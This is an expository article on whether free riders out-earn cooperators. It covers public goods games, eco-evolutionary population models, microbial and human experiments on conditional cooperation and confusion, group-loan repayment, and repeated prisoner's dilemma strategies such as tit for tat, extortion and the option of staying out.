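Producers persist even though they give away 99% of the sugar they make, because the value of sugar depends on how much there is. When producers are rare, the cells are close to starving, and the little extra sugar a producer keeps helps its growth more than making the enzyme slows it. When producers are common, every cell has plenty of sugar, and nonproducers grow faster because they don't make the enzyme. If the benefit were proportional to the amount of sugar, as in a linear public goods game, producers keeping so small a share would have disappeared.

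### Who competes with whom

Some critics suspect that these models implicitly rely on group selection. The models average each type's payoff over many temporary groups, and groups with enough cooperators produce more offspring, much as in the argument about Simpson's paradox. Károlyi and Scheuring's *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment* responds with a model that has no separate stage in which groups compete. Individuals play with randomly chosen neighbours. Then two individuals from anywhere in the population compare payoffs, and the one with the lower payoff is likely to adopt the other's strategy. This model yields the same replicator equation, and simulations with 2,000 individuals settled almost exactly where the equation predicts.

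The result depends on the two individuals having played in different groups. If people compare themselves only with members of their own group, a volunteer who earns 30 sees defectors who earn 40 but never sees the all-defector groups, where everyone earns 10. Volunteers would then copy defectors until no volunteers remained, even though the last volunteer in a group loses 20 by switching. Károlyi and Scheuring expect real populations to lie between these extremes, because neighbours often both compete and share benefits.

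Hauert and McAvoy point out that defection also spreads when the whole population is one group, even if the return factor is high enough for every player to gain by contributing. The same game can therefore end with everyone contributing if people work out their own best choice, or with everyone defecting if they imitate the highest earner.

### When defection shrinks the population

So far the population has stayed the same size however little it earned. In nature, a population that earns too little has fewer offspring and becomes sparser. *Evolutionary games and population dynamics* (Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli, 2006) adds this effect to the public goods game. Each group has a fixed number of places, some of them empty, and the players present divide the pot. With a return factor of 3, a contribution of 10 is worth 30 to the group, however many players share it.

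| Players present | Contributor gets back | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | –4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | –2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 |

When the population is dense, most groups are full and defectors spread. Payoffs fall, births no longer make up for deaths, and more places become empty. Once about 46% of the places are empty, a player meets only two others on average, and cooperators and defectors earn the same. If the population gets sparser, cooperators earn more. They spread, payoffs and births recover, the groups fill up, and defectors earn more again.

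The return factor determines whether this feedback prevents extinction. In a correction to their original analysis, Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli find that a population playing in groups with eight places dies out at a return factor of 2.3. At 5 it usually settles into a steady mixture, although it can still die out if it starts very sparse or with very many defectors. In a narrow range just below 2.77, the numbers of cooperators and defectors rise and fall in regular cycles.

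According to Archetti and Scheuring, when players can evolve any level of contribution, instead of all or nothing, small changes in the assumptions of the linear version of the model alter the outcome. With an S-shaped benefit, the population splits into a type that contributes a lot and a type that contributes very little.

Letting players stay out of the game has a similar effect to emptying places. Suppose anyone can decline to join a group and receive 12 instead. When everyone cooperates, defectors spread. When everyone defects, each player earns 10, so staying out is better. As more people stay out, the remaining groups shrink until a player earns more by contributing than by defecting, and the cycle starts again. This only happens if players can opt out, which bacteria sharing a test tube can't do.

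Deaths unrelated to defection can also thin out a population. When Károlyi and Scheuring raised the death rate in the threshold game, the share of cooperators among the survivors went up. An empty place contributes nothing, just like a defector, so it takes a defector's place in the mixture. In the five-player game with a threshold of three, cooperators settle at 62% of all places, so if only 62% are occupied, all the occupants are cooperators. But if deaths leave fewer than 38% occupied, even a population of only cooperators is below the tipping point, and cooperation suddenly disappears. A rise in cooperation could therefore be a warning that a collapse is near. Károlyi and Scheuring suggest looking for this pattern in laboratory microbes, whose density researchers can control.

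A mixture stays steady when both types grow at the same rate, even if their numbers differ. In *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks*, Roy, Anwar and colleagues (2026) extend the model of Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli, with settings chosen so that defectors outnumber cooperators by five to one at equilibrium. They linked 1,000 such populations in a network and let defectors move between them 100 times faster than cooperators. Cooperators came to outnumber defectors in about 35% of the populations, more often in those with many links. Defectors remained the majority across the network as a whole, where their density rose from 10% to 17% of the available space and that of cooperators rose from 2% to 10%.

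### A collapse that helped cooperators

In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) tested the link between population size and cooperation in yeast. They argue that the mix of strains can change as quickly as the size of the population, and that this can affect how well the population survives when its environment deteriorates fast.

Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) tested whether a population collapse caused by defectors could bring cooperators back in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*. They engineered producers and nonproducers of *E. coli* much like those in the earlier experiment on Simpson's paradox, but here the shared molecule switches on a gene for tolerating a different antibiotic, gentamicin. Gentamicin kills bacteria without the molecule, whereas in the earlier experiment they only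 grew slowly.

The researchers divided a population with 20% producers among small wells, putting about 10,000 cells in each, enough that every well had nearly the same mixture. The bacteria grew for 15.5 hours without the antibiotic so the molecule could build up, and a tenth of each culture then spent 8.5 hours with the antibiotic. Populations with fewer producers made less of the molecule and lost more cells. At the highest dose, 13 micrograms per millilitre, very few survived.

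The survivors went into a second plate, spread so thinly that each well received a few cells or none. The result for one typical 96-well plate was as follows.

| Contents of well | Number of wells |
|---|---|
| Producers only | 4 |
| Nonproducers only | 45 |
| Both | 5 |
| Empty | 42 |

After antibiotic treatment, only the all-producer wells recovered, typically to about 1,360 living cells each. Four such wells were enough to restart the population, at around 283 cells per millilitre averaged over the whole plate. Nearly all of those cells would have been producers, up from a fifth of the population at the start.

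The second half of this result is partly an estimate. Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues grew many replicate wells that held only producers or only nonproducers, measured how each kind fared, and combined those measurements with the proportion of each kind of well in the plate, counting mixed wells as zero. They also followed some complete plates to the end, and these recovered as well. The effect was less clear at lower doses because more cells survived and some nonproducers evolved their own resistance to gentamicin.

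In the experiment with 288 wells, the researchers had to dilute the bacteria to make the wells differ from each other. Here the antibiotic did most of the diluting. It killed so many cells because nonproducers had left the population short of the molecule. The computer model that Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues built beforehand goes further than the experiment. In the model, some offspring of cooperators become defectors by mutation, so defectors spread again after every recovery and the population crashes. A few groups that happen to contain only cooperators then start the next recovery.

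## Do free riders earn more in practice?

In laboratory experiments where nobody can reward or punish anyone, free riders earn more than the rest of their group, but their earnings fall from round to round because the others contribute less and less. Outside the laboratory, unselfish people tend to have higher incomes than selfish people, but that finding comes from comparing people across whole populations rather than within one group.

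### What people contribute and earn

In a typical experiment, each member of a group receives the same sum every round and decides, without talking to the others, how much of it to put in a shared pot. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) covers 237 such games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants in groups of 2 to 100. It excludes games in which players could talk, punish or reward each other. On average, people contributed 49% of their money in the first round, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round.

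The payoff rules ensure that the lowest contributor in a group earns the most. Experiments can show how much the others contribute, and therefore how much a free rider earns.

The table applies these averages to the game in which five players start with 10 each and the return factor is 3, except that players can now contribute any part of the 10. It assumes that whatever one player does, the other four behave like the average participant.

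| | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Earnings of a player who gives nothing | 21.8 | 16.6 |
| Earnings of an average player | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Earnings of a player who gives all 10 | 17.8 | 12.6 |

In every round, the free rider earns 4 more than the full contributor, which is the switching gain. But the free rider earns less in round 10 than the full contributor did in round 1. Over all ten rounds, the free rider earns about 192 and the full contributor about 152. If everyone in the group always contributed everything, each member would earn 300.

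### The eight-person experiment of 1977

Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), in *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior*, had groups of eight people play a social dilemma once, for much more money than most experimenters offered. The payoffs followed a rule that Dawes (1973), in *The Commons Dilemma Game*, had proposed for any number of players. A cooperator received $2.50 and a defector received $12, but each defection cost each of the eight members $1.50.

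| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $2.50 | – |
| 7 | $1.00 | $10.50 |
| 6 | –$0.50 | $9.00 |
| 3 | –$5.00 | $4.50 |
| 0 | – | $0 |

In this game, defectors earn $9.50 more than cooperators in the same group, and a cooperator who switches to defecting gains $8. Cooperators lose money unless at least seven of the eight members cooperate.

The experimenters compared four kinds of group. In groups that could not communicate, 30% of members cooperated. In groups that talked for ten minutes about an irrelevant topic, the share of people at various income levels in Eugene, 32% cooperated. In groups that could discuss the dilemma itself, 72% cooperated. In the last kind of group, members discussed the dilemma and then took turns announcing their choices. Everyone promised to cooperate, and 71% did. So neither getting to know each other for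 ten minutes nor making a promise the experimenters required made much difference.

Overall, 72% of people cooperated in groups that discussed the dilemma and 31% in groups that did not. If cooperators were spread randomly among the groups, the payoff rule implies the following average earnings.

| | Cooperator | Defector | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With discussion (72% cooperate) | –$0.44 | $7.56 | $1.80 |
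| Without discussion (31% cooperate) | –$4.75 | $3.26 | $0.78 |

Discussion raised earnings by about $4.30 for cooperators and defectors alike, since both benefit equally when other group members cooperate. Even so, the average cooperator in a group that had talked would have earned more by defecting in a group that had not.

The defectors may have suffered in ways that the payoffs don't measure. According to Dawes, participants told each other that anyone who defected would have to live with it for the rest of their life. Some asked to leave by the back door, and others were in tears. In a trial run where the choices were public, one of the cooperators shouted at the defectors and stormed out, and three defectors then waited in the room until the cooperators were likely to have gone. The researchers decided not to use groups of people who already knew each other, for fear of damaging their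 relationships. Defecting raised a person's payoff by $8, but the gain in utility was presumably smaller for people who dreaded meeting the others afterwards.

Dawes and colleagues also asked people what they expected the others to do. Cooperators expected others to cooperate, and defectors expected others to defect. Two other studies that Dawes reviewed found the same strong correlation. This pattern fits fear of being the only cooperator better than greed, because someone who wants to profit from other people's cooperation should be most tempted to defect when expecting a lot of it. Defectors also guessed the overall rate of cooperation more accurately than cooperators did, but they were no better at guessing which people would cooperate.

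If people cared only about money, their expectations of others should have made no difference, because defecting earned $8 more whatever the others did. Perhaps people wanted to cooperate but not to be exploited, or had misunderstood the payoffs. People may also form their expectations after deciding, by assuming that others are like themselves. Researchers have mostly argued over the first two explanations, fairness and misunderstanding, and use them to explain why contributions fall.

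### Conditional cooperation

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) classified half of their participants as conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more, and a third as free riders. They used a version of the strategy method, in which participants state in advance what they would do in every possible situation.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, then used the method to explain the decline. In Zurich, 140 students played in groups of four with 20 tokens each, and every token contributed paid 0.4 to each group member. All the students had to answer ten questions about the rules and payoffs correctly before the experiment started.

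In one part, each student filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group then contributed according to their table, while the other three contributed amounts they had chosen beforehand. Students therefore had a reason to fill in the table honestly, which for a selfish student meant writing 0 in all 21 rows.

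| Type | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 55% |
| Free riders, who never contribute | 23% |
| "Triangle" contributors, who match others up to a point and then give less | 12% |
| Unclassifiable | 10% |

In the other part, the same students played ten rounds in groups that the computer reshuffled each time. They also guessed what the others would contribute and earned a little extra for accuracy. Contributions and guesses fell in all six sessions, and contributions were nearly always lower than guesses.

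Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions decline because most conditional cooperators are imperfect, contributing somewhat less than they expect from others. Suppose everyone in the five-player game contributes 80% of what they expect the others to give on average. After each round, their new expectation is halfway between the old one and what the others actually gave. If they expect 6 at first, they contribute 4.8. They then expect 5.4 and contribute 4.3, and by round 10 they contribute 1.9, even though none of them is a free rider. Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations also showed contributions falling when every player was an imperfect conditional cooperator.

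An experiment by the economist James Andreoni gives another reason to doubt that players simply learn to free ride. Contributions went back up when the game restarted. If they had fallen only because players learned that contributing loses money, they should have stayed low.

### Confusion and learning

Burton-Chellew and West defend the other explanation, that many players contribute at first because they misunderstand the payoffs and then learn from experience that contributing costs them money. Both explanations predict that contributions will decline, so Burton-Chellew and West compared what each predicts about the speed of the decline. If players are reacting to unfairness, the speed should depend on who is in the group, not on the group's size or the return on a contribution. If players learn by trial and error, the speed should depend on how easily they can see the effect of their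 own choices.

In the five-player game, a player's own choice changes their payoff by 4, while the four companions' choices can change it by up to 24. A player who contributes more may therefore earn more in that round, simply because the others happened to contribute more too. Burton-Chellew and West measure a player's influence as the share of the possible range of payoffs that depends on the player's own choice:

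$$\text{influence} = \frac{1-r/N}{(1-r/N) + (N-1)\,r/N} = \frac{4}{4+24} \approx 14\%$$

Influence is higher in smaller groups and at lower returns. In Fischbacher and Gächter's game it is 33%.

To see how fast confused people learn, Burton-Chellew and West had 216 participants play a public goods game without knowing it. Participants could put up to 20 coins in a "black box" and then saw how many came out. They did not know that other people's coins affected the result, and at most five guessed that the experiment was about anything social. With three players, each having 43% influence over their own payoff, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. Where influence was 11% or 12%, because the group was larger or the return higher, contributions finished at just over 50%.

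The 237 published games followed the same pattern, with contributions falling faster where players had more influence. Influence also mattered less when players could see what their companions earned. That fits the idea that players learn to contribute less, since a player who sees everyone's earnings can tell at once that low contributors earn more. Burton-Chellew and West also tried several models of fair-minded players, including one in which players tolerate free riders for longer when contributing does more good. None predicted the speed of the decline as well as influence did.

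They also studied ten games in which contributing everything was best for both the player and the group. Players contributed only 66% at first. Altruists would have contributed everything, so the shortfall points to confusion or to the kind of spite that Saijo and Nakamura were looking for.

The analysis is limited because it uses averages for whole groups and includes no studies published after 2017. The black-box experiment shows how people behave when they are confused because researchers withheld the rules, but participants in an ordinary experiment have read them. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) also compared a limited-information game with a standard one and concluded the opposite, that simple learning cannot produce the pattern usually attributed to conditional cooperators. But in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public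 goods games* (2015), a rule of trying to raise one's own income explained individual behaviour best, and conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of cooperating were clearer.

### Separating the two explanations

In most experiments, players learn both what the others contributed and what they themselves earned, so a decline in contributions could be a response to either. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated these two explanations in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*. They used Fischbacher and Gächter's instructions and payoffs with 616 participants in Lausanne, who played nine rounds in fixed groups of four.

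| What players saw after each round | Fall in contributions per round |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.0 points |
| The others' contributions | 1.9 points |
| Their own earnings | 3.6 points |
| Both | about 3.4 points |

Players who understood the game could work out their own earnings from what the others contributed, so they would have learned nothing new from seeing those earnings. Yet showing players earnings as well as contributions made contributions fall about 1.5 points a round faster. This is good evidence that at least some players had not understood the payoffs.

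The evidence against conditional cooperation is weaker. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible, because the difference between 1.0 and 1.9 was not statistically significant. But only 21 groups saw nothing, and the confidence interval extends to an effect of about 2.2 points a round. That would be larger than the 1.7-point gap between players who saw only their earnings and those who saw only the others' contributions.

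Before the main game, each participant also played one round with three computer players that chose at random. Contributing could not help anyone, but 82% contributed, giving 41% of their money on average. After the main game they played another such round and gave 27% to 35%, depending on what they had been shown in between. When asked whether the choice that earns a player the most depends on what the others do, 72% wrongly answered "yes" or "sometimes". People who got this wrong were more likely to give money to the computers. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that many supposed conditional cooperators are self-interested people who think they earn more by doing what the others do.

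Finally, they asked participants about their motives. Of those asked, 54% wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and another 6% wanted to make more than the others. But 28% wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12% wanted the group to earn as much as possible, even at their own expense. Some people may have been embarrassed to admit to selfishness, but if the answers are accurate, two people in five had a motive for contributing that did not depend on any mistake.

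### How many players are confused?

Estimates of confusion vary widely, largely because researchers ask different questions. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024), Wang and colleagues made participants pass a quiz on the game's incentives before playing. When tested afterwards, only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in another misunderstood the game.

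Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of the participants in the second study still got a question from Burton-Chellew's earlier work wrong. The question was whether the amount that earns a player the most depends on what the others contribute. Wang and colleagues had instead asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others contributed 30 in total. Someone who understands the payoffs in this game should answer both correctly. Strømland and colleagues think some people get only Burton-Chellew's question wrong because they believe their own choice can influence the others in the same round. Wang and colleagues found no link between this mistake and how people played, but with 72 participants they could easily have missed one. In an earlier experiment with 2,042 participants,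 about 40% incorrectly answered a question more like Wang's, also asked after a quiz, and the confused people did play differently.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with a shorter quiz, so they could not show that their long quiz had removed the confusion. Wang and colleagues' participants still gave substantial amounts to computer players. In the experiment with 2,042 people, confusion depended on whether the instructions described the choice as giving to the pot or taking from it. In their *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues maintain that experimenters should try to minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

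Self-reported misunderstanding was also low in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, where only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task. This is a weak test, because people who are mistaken about a game usually don't know it.

Confusion and conditional cooperation probably both play a part. Confusion explains why people give money to computers and why contributions fall faster when players see their own earnings. It does not easily explain why contributions recover after a restart. The lower contributor in a group earns more whether the others contributed out of kindness or by mistake, but the explanation affects what would raise contributions. If people are conditional cooperators, convincing them that others are contributing should help. If they are confused and selfish, as Burton-Chellew and West believe, cooperation will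 last only where contributing earns them more than free riding.

### Five years of group loans

Laboratory games last an hour or two, but *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) follows a real dilemma in Sierra Leone over five years. A lender there makes loans to groups of about five people, who repay in monthly instalments. If a group doesn't repay in full, none of its members can borrow again. Members are therefore tempted to pay less than their share and let the others make up the difference. This is a threshold game, so paying is sometimes the better choice.

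The data cover 47,931 payments by 1,589 groups with 7,108 members. Repayment started high, declined over the course of a loan, and jumped when the next one began. Before each new loan, the lender's staff reminded members of their responsibilities. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of the instalment that arrived within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month, then rose by 4.24 points at the start of the next loan, although the groups had mostly the same members. Repayment fell faster with each new loan, even among the 197 groups that received five loans, so the removal of failing groups cannot explain the pattern.

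Sabin and colleagues argue that the borrowers were neither learning nor calculating, because some groups repaid much of a loan and still lost their access to credit, which is worse than repaying it all or paying nothing. In 73 interviews, borrowers and staff described members becoming "relaxed" and "tired of paying". The researchers think cooperation takes effort, and that people gradually stop making that effort until something reminds them why they should. A reminder could also restore members' confidence in each other, so the rebounds may fit conditional cooperation too. The lender did not record how much each member paid, so the data can't show how much better off the free riders were than the members who covered for them.

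### Income and children

In *Generosity pays*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2018) compared selfish and unselfish people on income and number of children, which economists and evolutionary biologists usually use to measure success. Unselfish people tended to have higher incomes and more children, both in two studies that compared people at one point in time and in two that followed the same people over several years.

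According to Neuroscience News' *Have Being Selfish Affects Reproduction and Earnings*, the researchers defined unselfishness as wanting to help others because you care about their welfare. They measured attitudes, such as how important people thought helping was, and behaviour, such as how often and how much people gave money or time. Kimmo Eriksson, one of the researchers, told the psychology news site PsyPost that the results held in both European and American data. People who were more generous at one point also tended to have larger increases in income and number of children over the following years.

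That order of events makes it less likely that people became generous simply because they were already rich, but it doesn't show that generosity raised their incomes. Education or good health, for example, might make people both more helpful and better paid later. The researchers suspect that generous people do well because they have better relationships, but Eriksson said their data could not test this. They also left open whether the link exists in other parts of the world (Medical Xpress, 2018). Brent Simpson, another of the researchers, added that it is debatable how unselfish it is to have more children.

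These results don't contradict the laboratory experiments, which compare members of the same group. A survey compares a generous person with selfish people all over the country, most of whom belong to other firms, families and neighbourhoods. A generous employee in a helpful team might earn more than the average selfish person but less than a selfish teammate, like the cooperators in a group with only one defector. Researchers would need the incomes of people who work together to test this.

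The surveys also measured more than contributions to public goods. Someone who helps a neighbour move house may get help in return, while someone who contributes to an anonymous pot gets no thanks. Outside the laboratory, people can also often choose whom to work with and penalise those who let them down, which players in a standard public goods game cannot do.

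## When do cooperators out-earn defectors?

Cooperators can out-earn defectors on average when players meet the same partner repeatedly or can refuse to play, although a defector still earns more than any cooperator they exploit. When players can punish, cooperators can also out-earn the defectors in their own group. The standard public goods game doesn't allow repeated play with the same partner, refusal or punishment.

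### Ten rounds with the same partner

The most common payoffs in research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*. Suppose two people play ten rounds with these payoffs. One plays tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. The other always defects. The tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. The defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14.

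| Ten-round total for | Against tit for tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defector | 14 | 10 |

If a fraction p of the partners a player may meet use tit for tat and the rest always defect, the expected totals are

$$\text{tit for tat: } 9 + 21p \qquad\qquad \text{constant defector: } 10 + 4p$$

Tit for tat out-earns defection on average when more than 1 in 17 of its partners also play tit for tat. The threshold is this low because a tit-for-tat player earns 16 points more than a defector would when paired with another tit-for-tat player, and only 1 point less when paired with a defector.

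Tit-for-tat players out-earn defectors when their share of the population exceeds 1/(2n – 3), where n is the number of rounds. This threshold is a third for three rounds and about half a percent for 100. With only two rounds, a defector gets 6 from a tit-for-tat partner, the same as a tit-for-tat player would, so tit-for-tat players can't out-earn defectors.

Partners meet at random here, as in a well-mixed population. After the first round, though, a tit-for-tat player cooperates only with partners who cooperated in the previous round, so the benefits go mostly to other cooperators. This is assortment again, produced by how players behave rather than whom they meet.

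A player who knows that the tenth round is the last can cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32 against tit for tat's 27. If both players expect this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth round, so the ninth effectively becomes the last and the same reasoning applies to it. Experimenters often avoid this problem by not telling players when the game will end.

### Winning a tournament without winning a match

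A tit-for-tat player never finishes ahead of its partner, only level or 5 points behind. The partner goes 5 points ahead by defecting while the tit-for-tat player cooperates. The tit-for-tat player then defects in every round up to and including the one in which the partner next cooperates, and that round levels the score.

Tit for tat nevertheless won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between strategies submitted by theorists. Axelrod ranked the strategies by their total points across all matches. Suppose five tit-for-tat players and 15 constant defectors each play everyone else once. Each tit-for-tat player draws four matches and loses 15, but collects 4 × 30 + 15 × 9 = 255 points. Each defector wins five matches, draws 14 and collects 5 × 14 + 14 × 10 = 210 points.

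Tit for tat does poorly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* lists the strategies that replaced it as champion, including generous tit for tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection, followed by win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. After an accidental defection, two players using it both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

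### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found strategies that do the opposite of tit for tat. An extortionate player never finishes behind a partner in the long run, whatever the partner does. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, explain how these strategies work. The player looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. With the right four probabilities, the two players' long-run payoffs per round always satisfy

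$$\text{own payoff} - P = \chi\,(\text{partner's payoff} - P)$$

where χ (chi) is the extortion factor, a number above 1. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a factor of 3, one set of probabilities is as follows.

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the partner defected | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 (27%) |
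| Both defected | 0 |

If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven. The extortioner averages 3.73 a round and the partner 1.91, so the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the partner's. If the partner always defects, both get 1. The partner can therefore earn more than 1 only if the extortioner gains three times as much, and the partner earns the most by cooperating in every round.

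Extortion does poorly in a population because extortioners meet each other. Two extortioners earn 1 point each per round, whereas two unconditional cooperators earn 3 each. In a large, well-mixed population of the two types, an extortioner earns 1.82 points per round more than any cooperator it is paired with, but extortioners average less than cooperators once they make up more than four ninths of the population.

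Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations whose members could adopt any strategy based on the previous round. Extortion did well only in very small populations, where lowering a rival's payoff helps almost as much as raising one's own. With their settings, its advantage disappeared above about ten players. Extortioners still helped cooperation start. They earn the same as constant defectors when the two meet, so they can become common by chance in a population of defectors, and more cooperative strategies can then replace them.

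The outcome changes if extortioners and their victims belong to separate populations, such as animals and the microbes living inside them, because extortioners then never meet their own kind. In a simulation where the microbes evolved faster than their hosts, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus. The hosts won because they evolved more slowly and so did not give up extortion as soon as constant defection became more profitable.

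Within a single population, extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones, according to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012). *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) found that evolving populations spend a disproportionate amount of time near "generous" strategies. Like an extortionate player, a generous player fixes the relation between the two payoffs, but it measures them from the reward for mutual cooperation and accepts the larger share of any shortfall. It never earns more than its opponent, which is also true of a tit-for-tat player.

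### People against extortionate programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds against either an extortionate or a generous computer program, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced.

| Program | Program's earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | €0.192 |
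| Mildly extortionate | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners on average and the generous ones earned less, as the theory predicts. But the generous programs earned more than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated in 68% of rounds with a generous program and in only 34% with an extortionate one. Against the strongly extortionate program, cooperating 10 percentage points less often made a student earn about 1.1 cents less per round and the program 2.9 cents less.

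The students may have been slow to learn which reply paid best, but both kinds of program gave them similar financial reasons to cooperate. More than half said afterwards that equality affected their decisions, so resentment of unfairness is a plausible explanation.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result in longer games where people knew they were playing a computer. After a period of learning, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than mutual cooperation would have paid. People may mind being exploited by a program less than by a person, or may simply need more rounds to learn which response is profitable. Because both conditions changed at once, it is hard to tell which mattered.

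### Evolution towards the maximum payoff

In many earlier models of repeated play, cooperation evolves only if cooperators give up little compared with the benefit they produce. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found that this limit largely disappears in large populations where many new strategies arise. In each generation of the simulations, each player plays an endlessly repeated game with randomly chosen partners. Most players then tend to copy others who earned more, but a small fraction mutate, meaning they switch to a random strategy.

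Populations of 100 players stayed at low payoffs in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, the population reached the highest possible average payoff in all of them. When players remembered two rounds instead of one, the population also reached the highest possible average in nearly all the other games, including versions of Chicken and Assurance. In some of these games, two players earn most by taking turns to defect, and the populations evolved to do that. In the donation game, cooperation survived even when its cost was as high as 99.7% of the benefit.

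Once cooperation is established and defectors are rare, forgiving strategies don't lower a player's payoff, so players gradually become too lenient and defectors can exploit them. A large population with a steady supply of mutants slows this drift because it contains a mixture of strategies. Mutation also helps a population escape universal defection by introducing strategies like tit for tat, but too much mutation overwhelms selection.

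The result covers only pairs who can respond to each other. In most of the simulations, the game never ends, and the method works much less well unless mutation favours strategies that respond almost deterministically to earlier play. In a group of five, a player who stops contributing to retaliate against one defector also hurts the other three players.

### The freedom not to play

Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, proposed that cooperators can do better than defectors simply by being more willing to play. Suppose a large population is half cooperators and half defectors, who meet in random pairs. Two cooperators earn 2 each, and two defectors lose 2 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gains 4 and the cooperator loses 4. If everyone has to play, cooperators lose 1 per meeting on average and defectors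 gain 1.

Now suppose either person can decline, in which case both get nothing. Cooperators always agree to play, while defectors agree one time in five.

| | Meetings that lead to a game | Average per game played | Average per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |
| Defector | 12% | 3 | 0.36 |

Defectors earn three times as much as cooperators in the games they play, but they play so few that cooperators earn more per meeting. The population as a whole averages 0.48 per meeting instead of 0, because most of the games that don't take place would have involved a defector.

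The difference in willingness to play has to be large. In this example, cooperators earn more than defectors only if defectors accept fewer than about 27% of their chances to play.

In the eight-person experiment of 1977, defectors expected others to defect and cooperators expected others to cooperate. A defector with that belief expects to lose 2 by playing, while a cooperator expects to gain 2, so defectors may turn down a game that would earn them 3 on average. Cooperators' advantage would shrink if defectors found out how many people actually cooperate.

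In Orbell and Dawes's laboratory experiments, people earned more overall when they could choose whether to enter a game, and intending cooperators did better compared with intending defectors. This was because intending cooperators entered more often. They showed no ability to recognise and avoid intending defectors.

Leaving a group could have the opposite effect. In the five-player group with three cooperators and two defectors, where cooperators earn 18 and defectors 28, a cooperator offered 20 elsewhere would earn more by leaving, while a defector would earn more by staying. Cooperators who care only about money should therefore leave first. But *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* reports that cooperators in experiments from 1984 did not leave more often than defectors.

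### Loners

Letting players stay out can also keep cooperators in a population, even when all players are equally optimistic. In 2002, Hauert and colleagues introduced a model with a third type of player, the loner, who takes a small fixed income instead of joining a public goods game. Defectors, loners and cooperators replace one another in turn, as in the earlier example where anyone could take 12 instead of joining a group.

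If a loner again gets 12, cooperators out-earn defectors when more than about 46% of the population stays out, because groups are then small enough on average. When fewer people stay out, defectors earn more.

All three types earn the same at one particular mixture, with 46% loners, 49% defectors and 5% cooperators. *Volunteering in Public Goods games* (Hauert, 2003) shows that under the replicator equation a population circles around this mixture forever without settling there. Over a full cycle each type ends up as common as it started, which is possible only if all three have earned the same on average. The option to stay out saves cooperators from extinction, but because loners always earn 12, cooperators and defectors also average only 12 in the long run.

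A better outside option mostly helps cooperators. Among those who take part, the share of cooperators has to be just large enough that taking part earns as much as staying out. That share is one in ten when loners get 12 and one in two when they get 20. Raising the return factor helps cooperators at first, but further increases mainly benefit defectors. With a return factor of 2 or less, the cycle does not occur, and the population keeps returning to a state in which everyone stays out.

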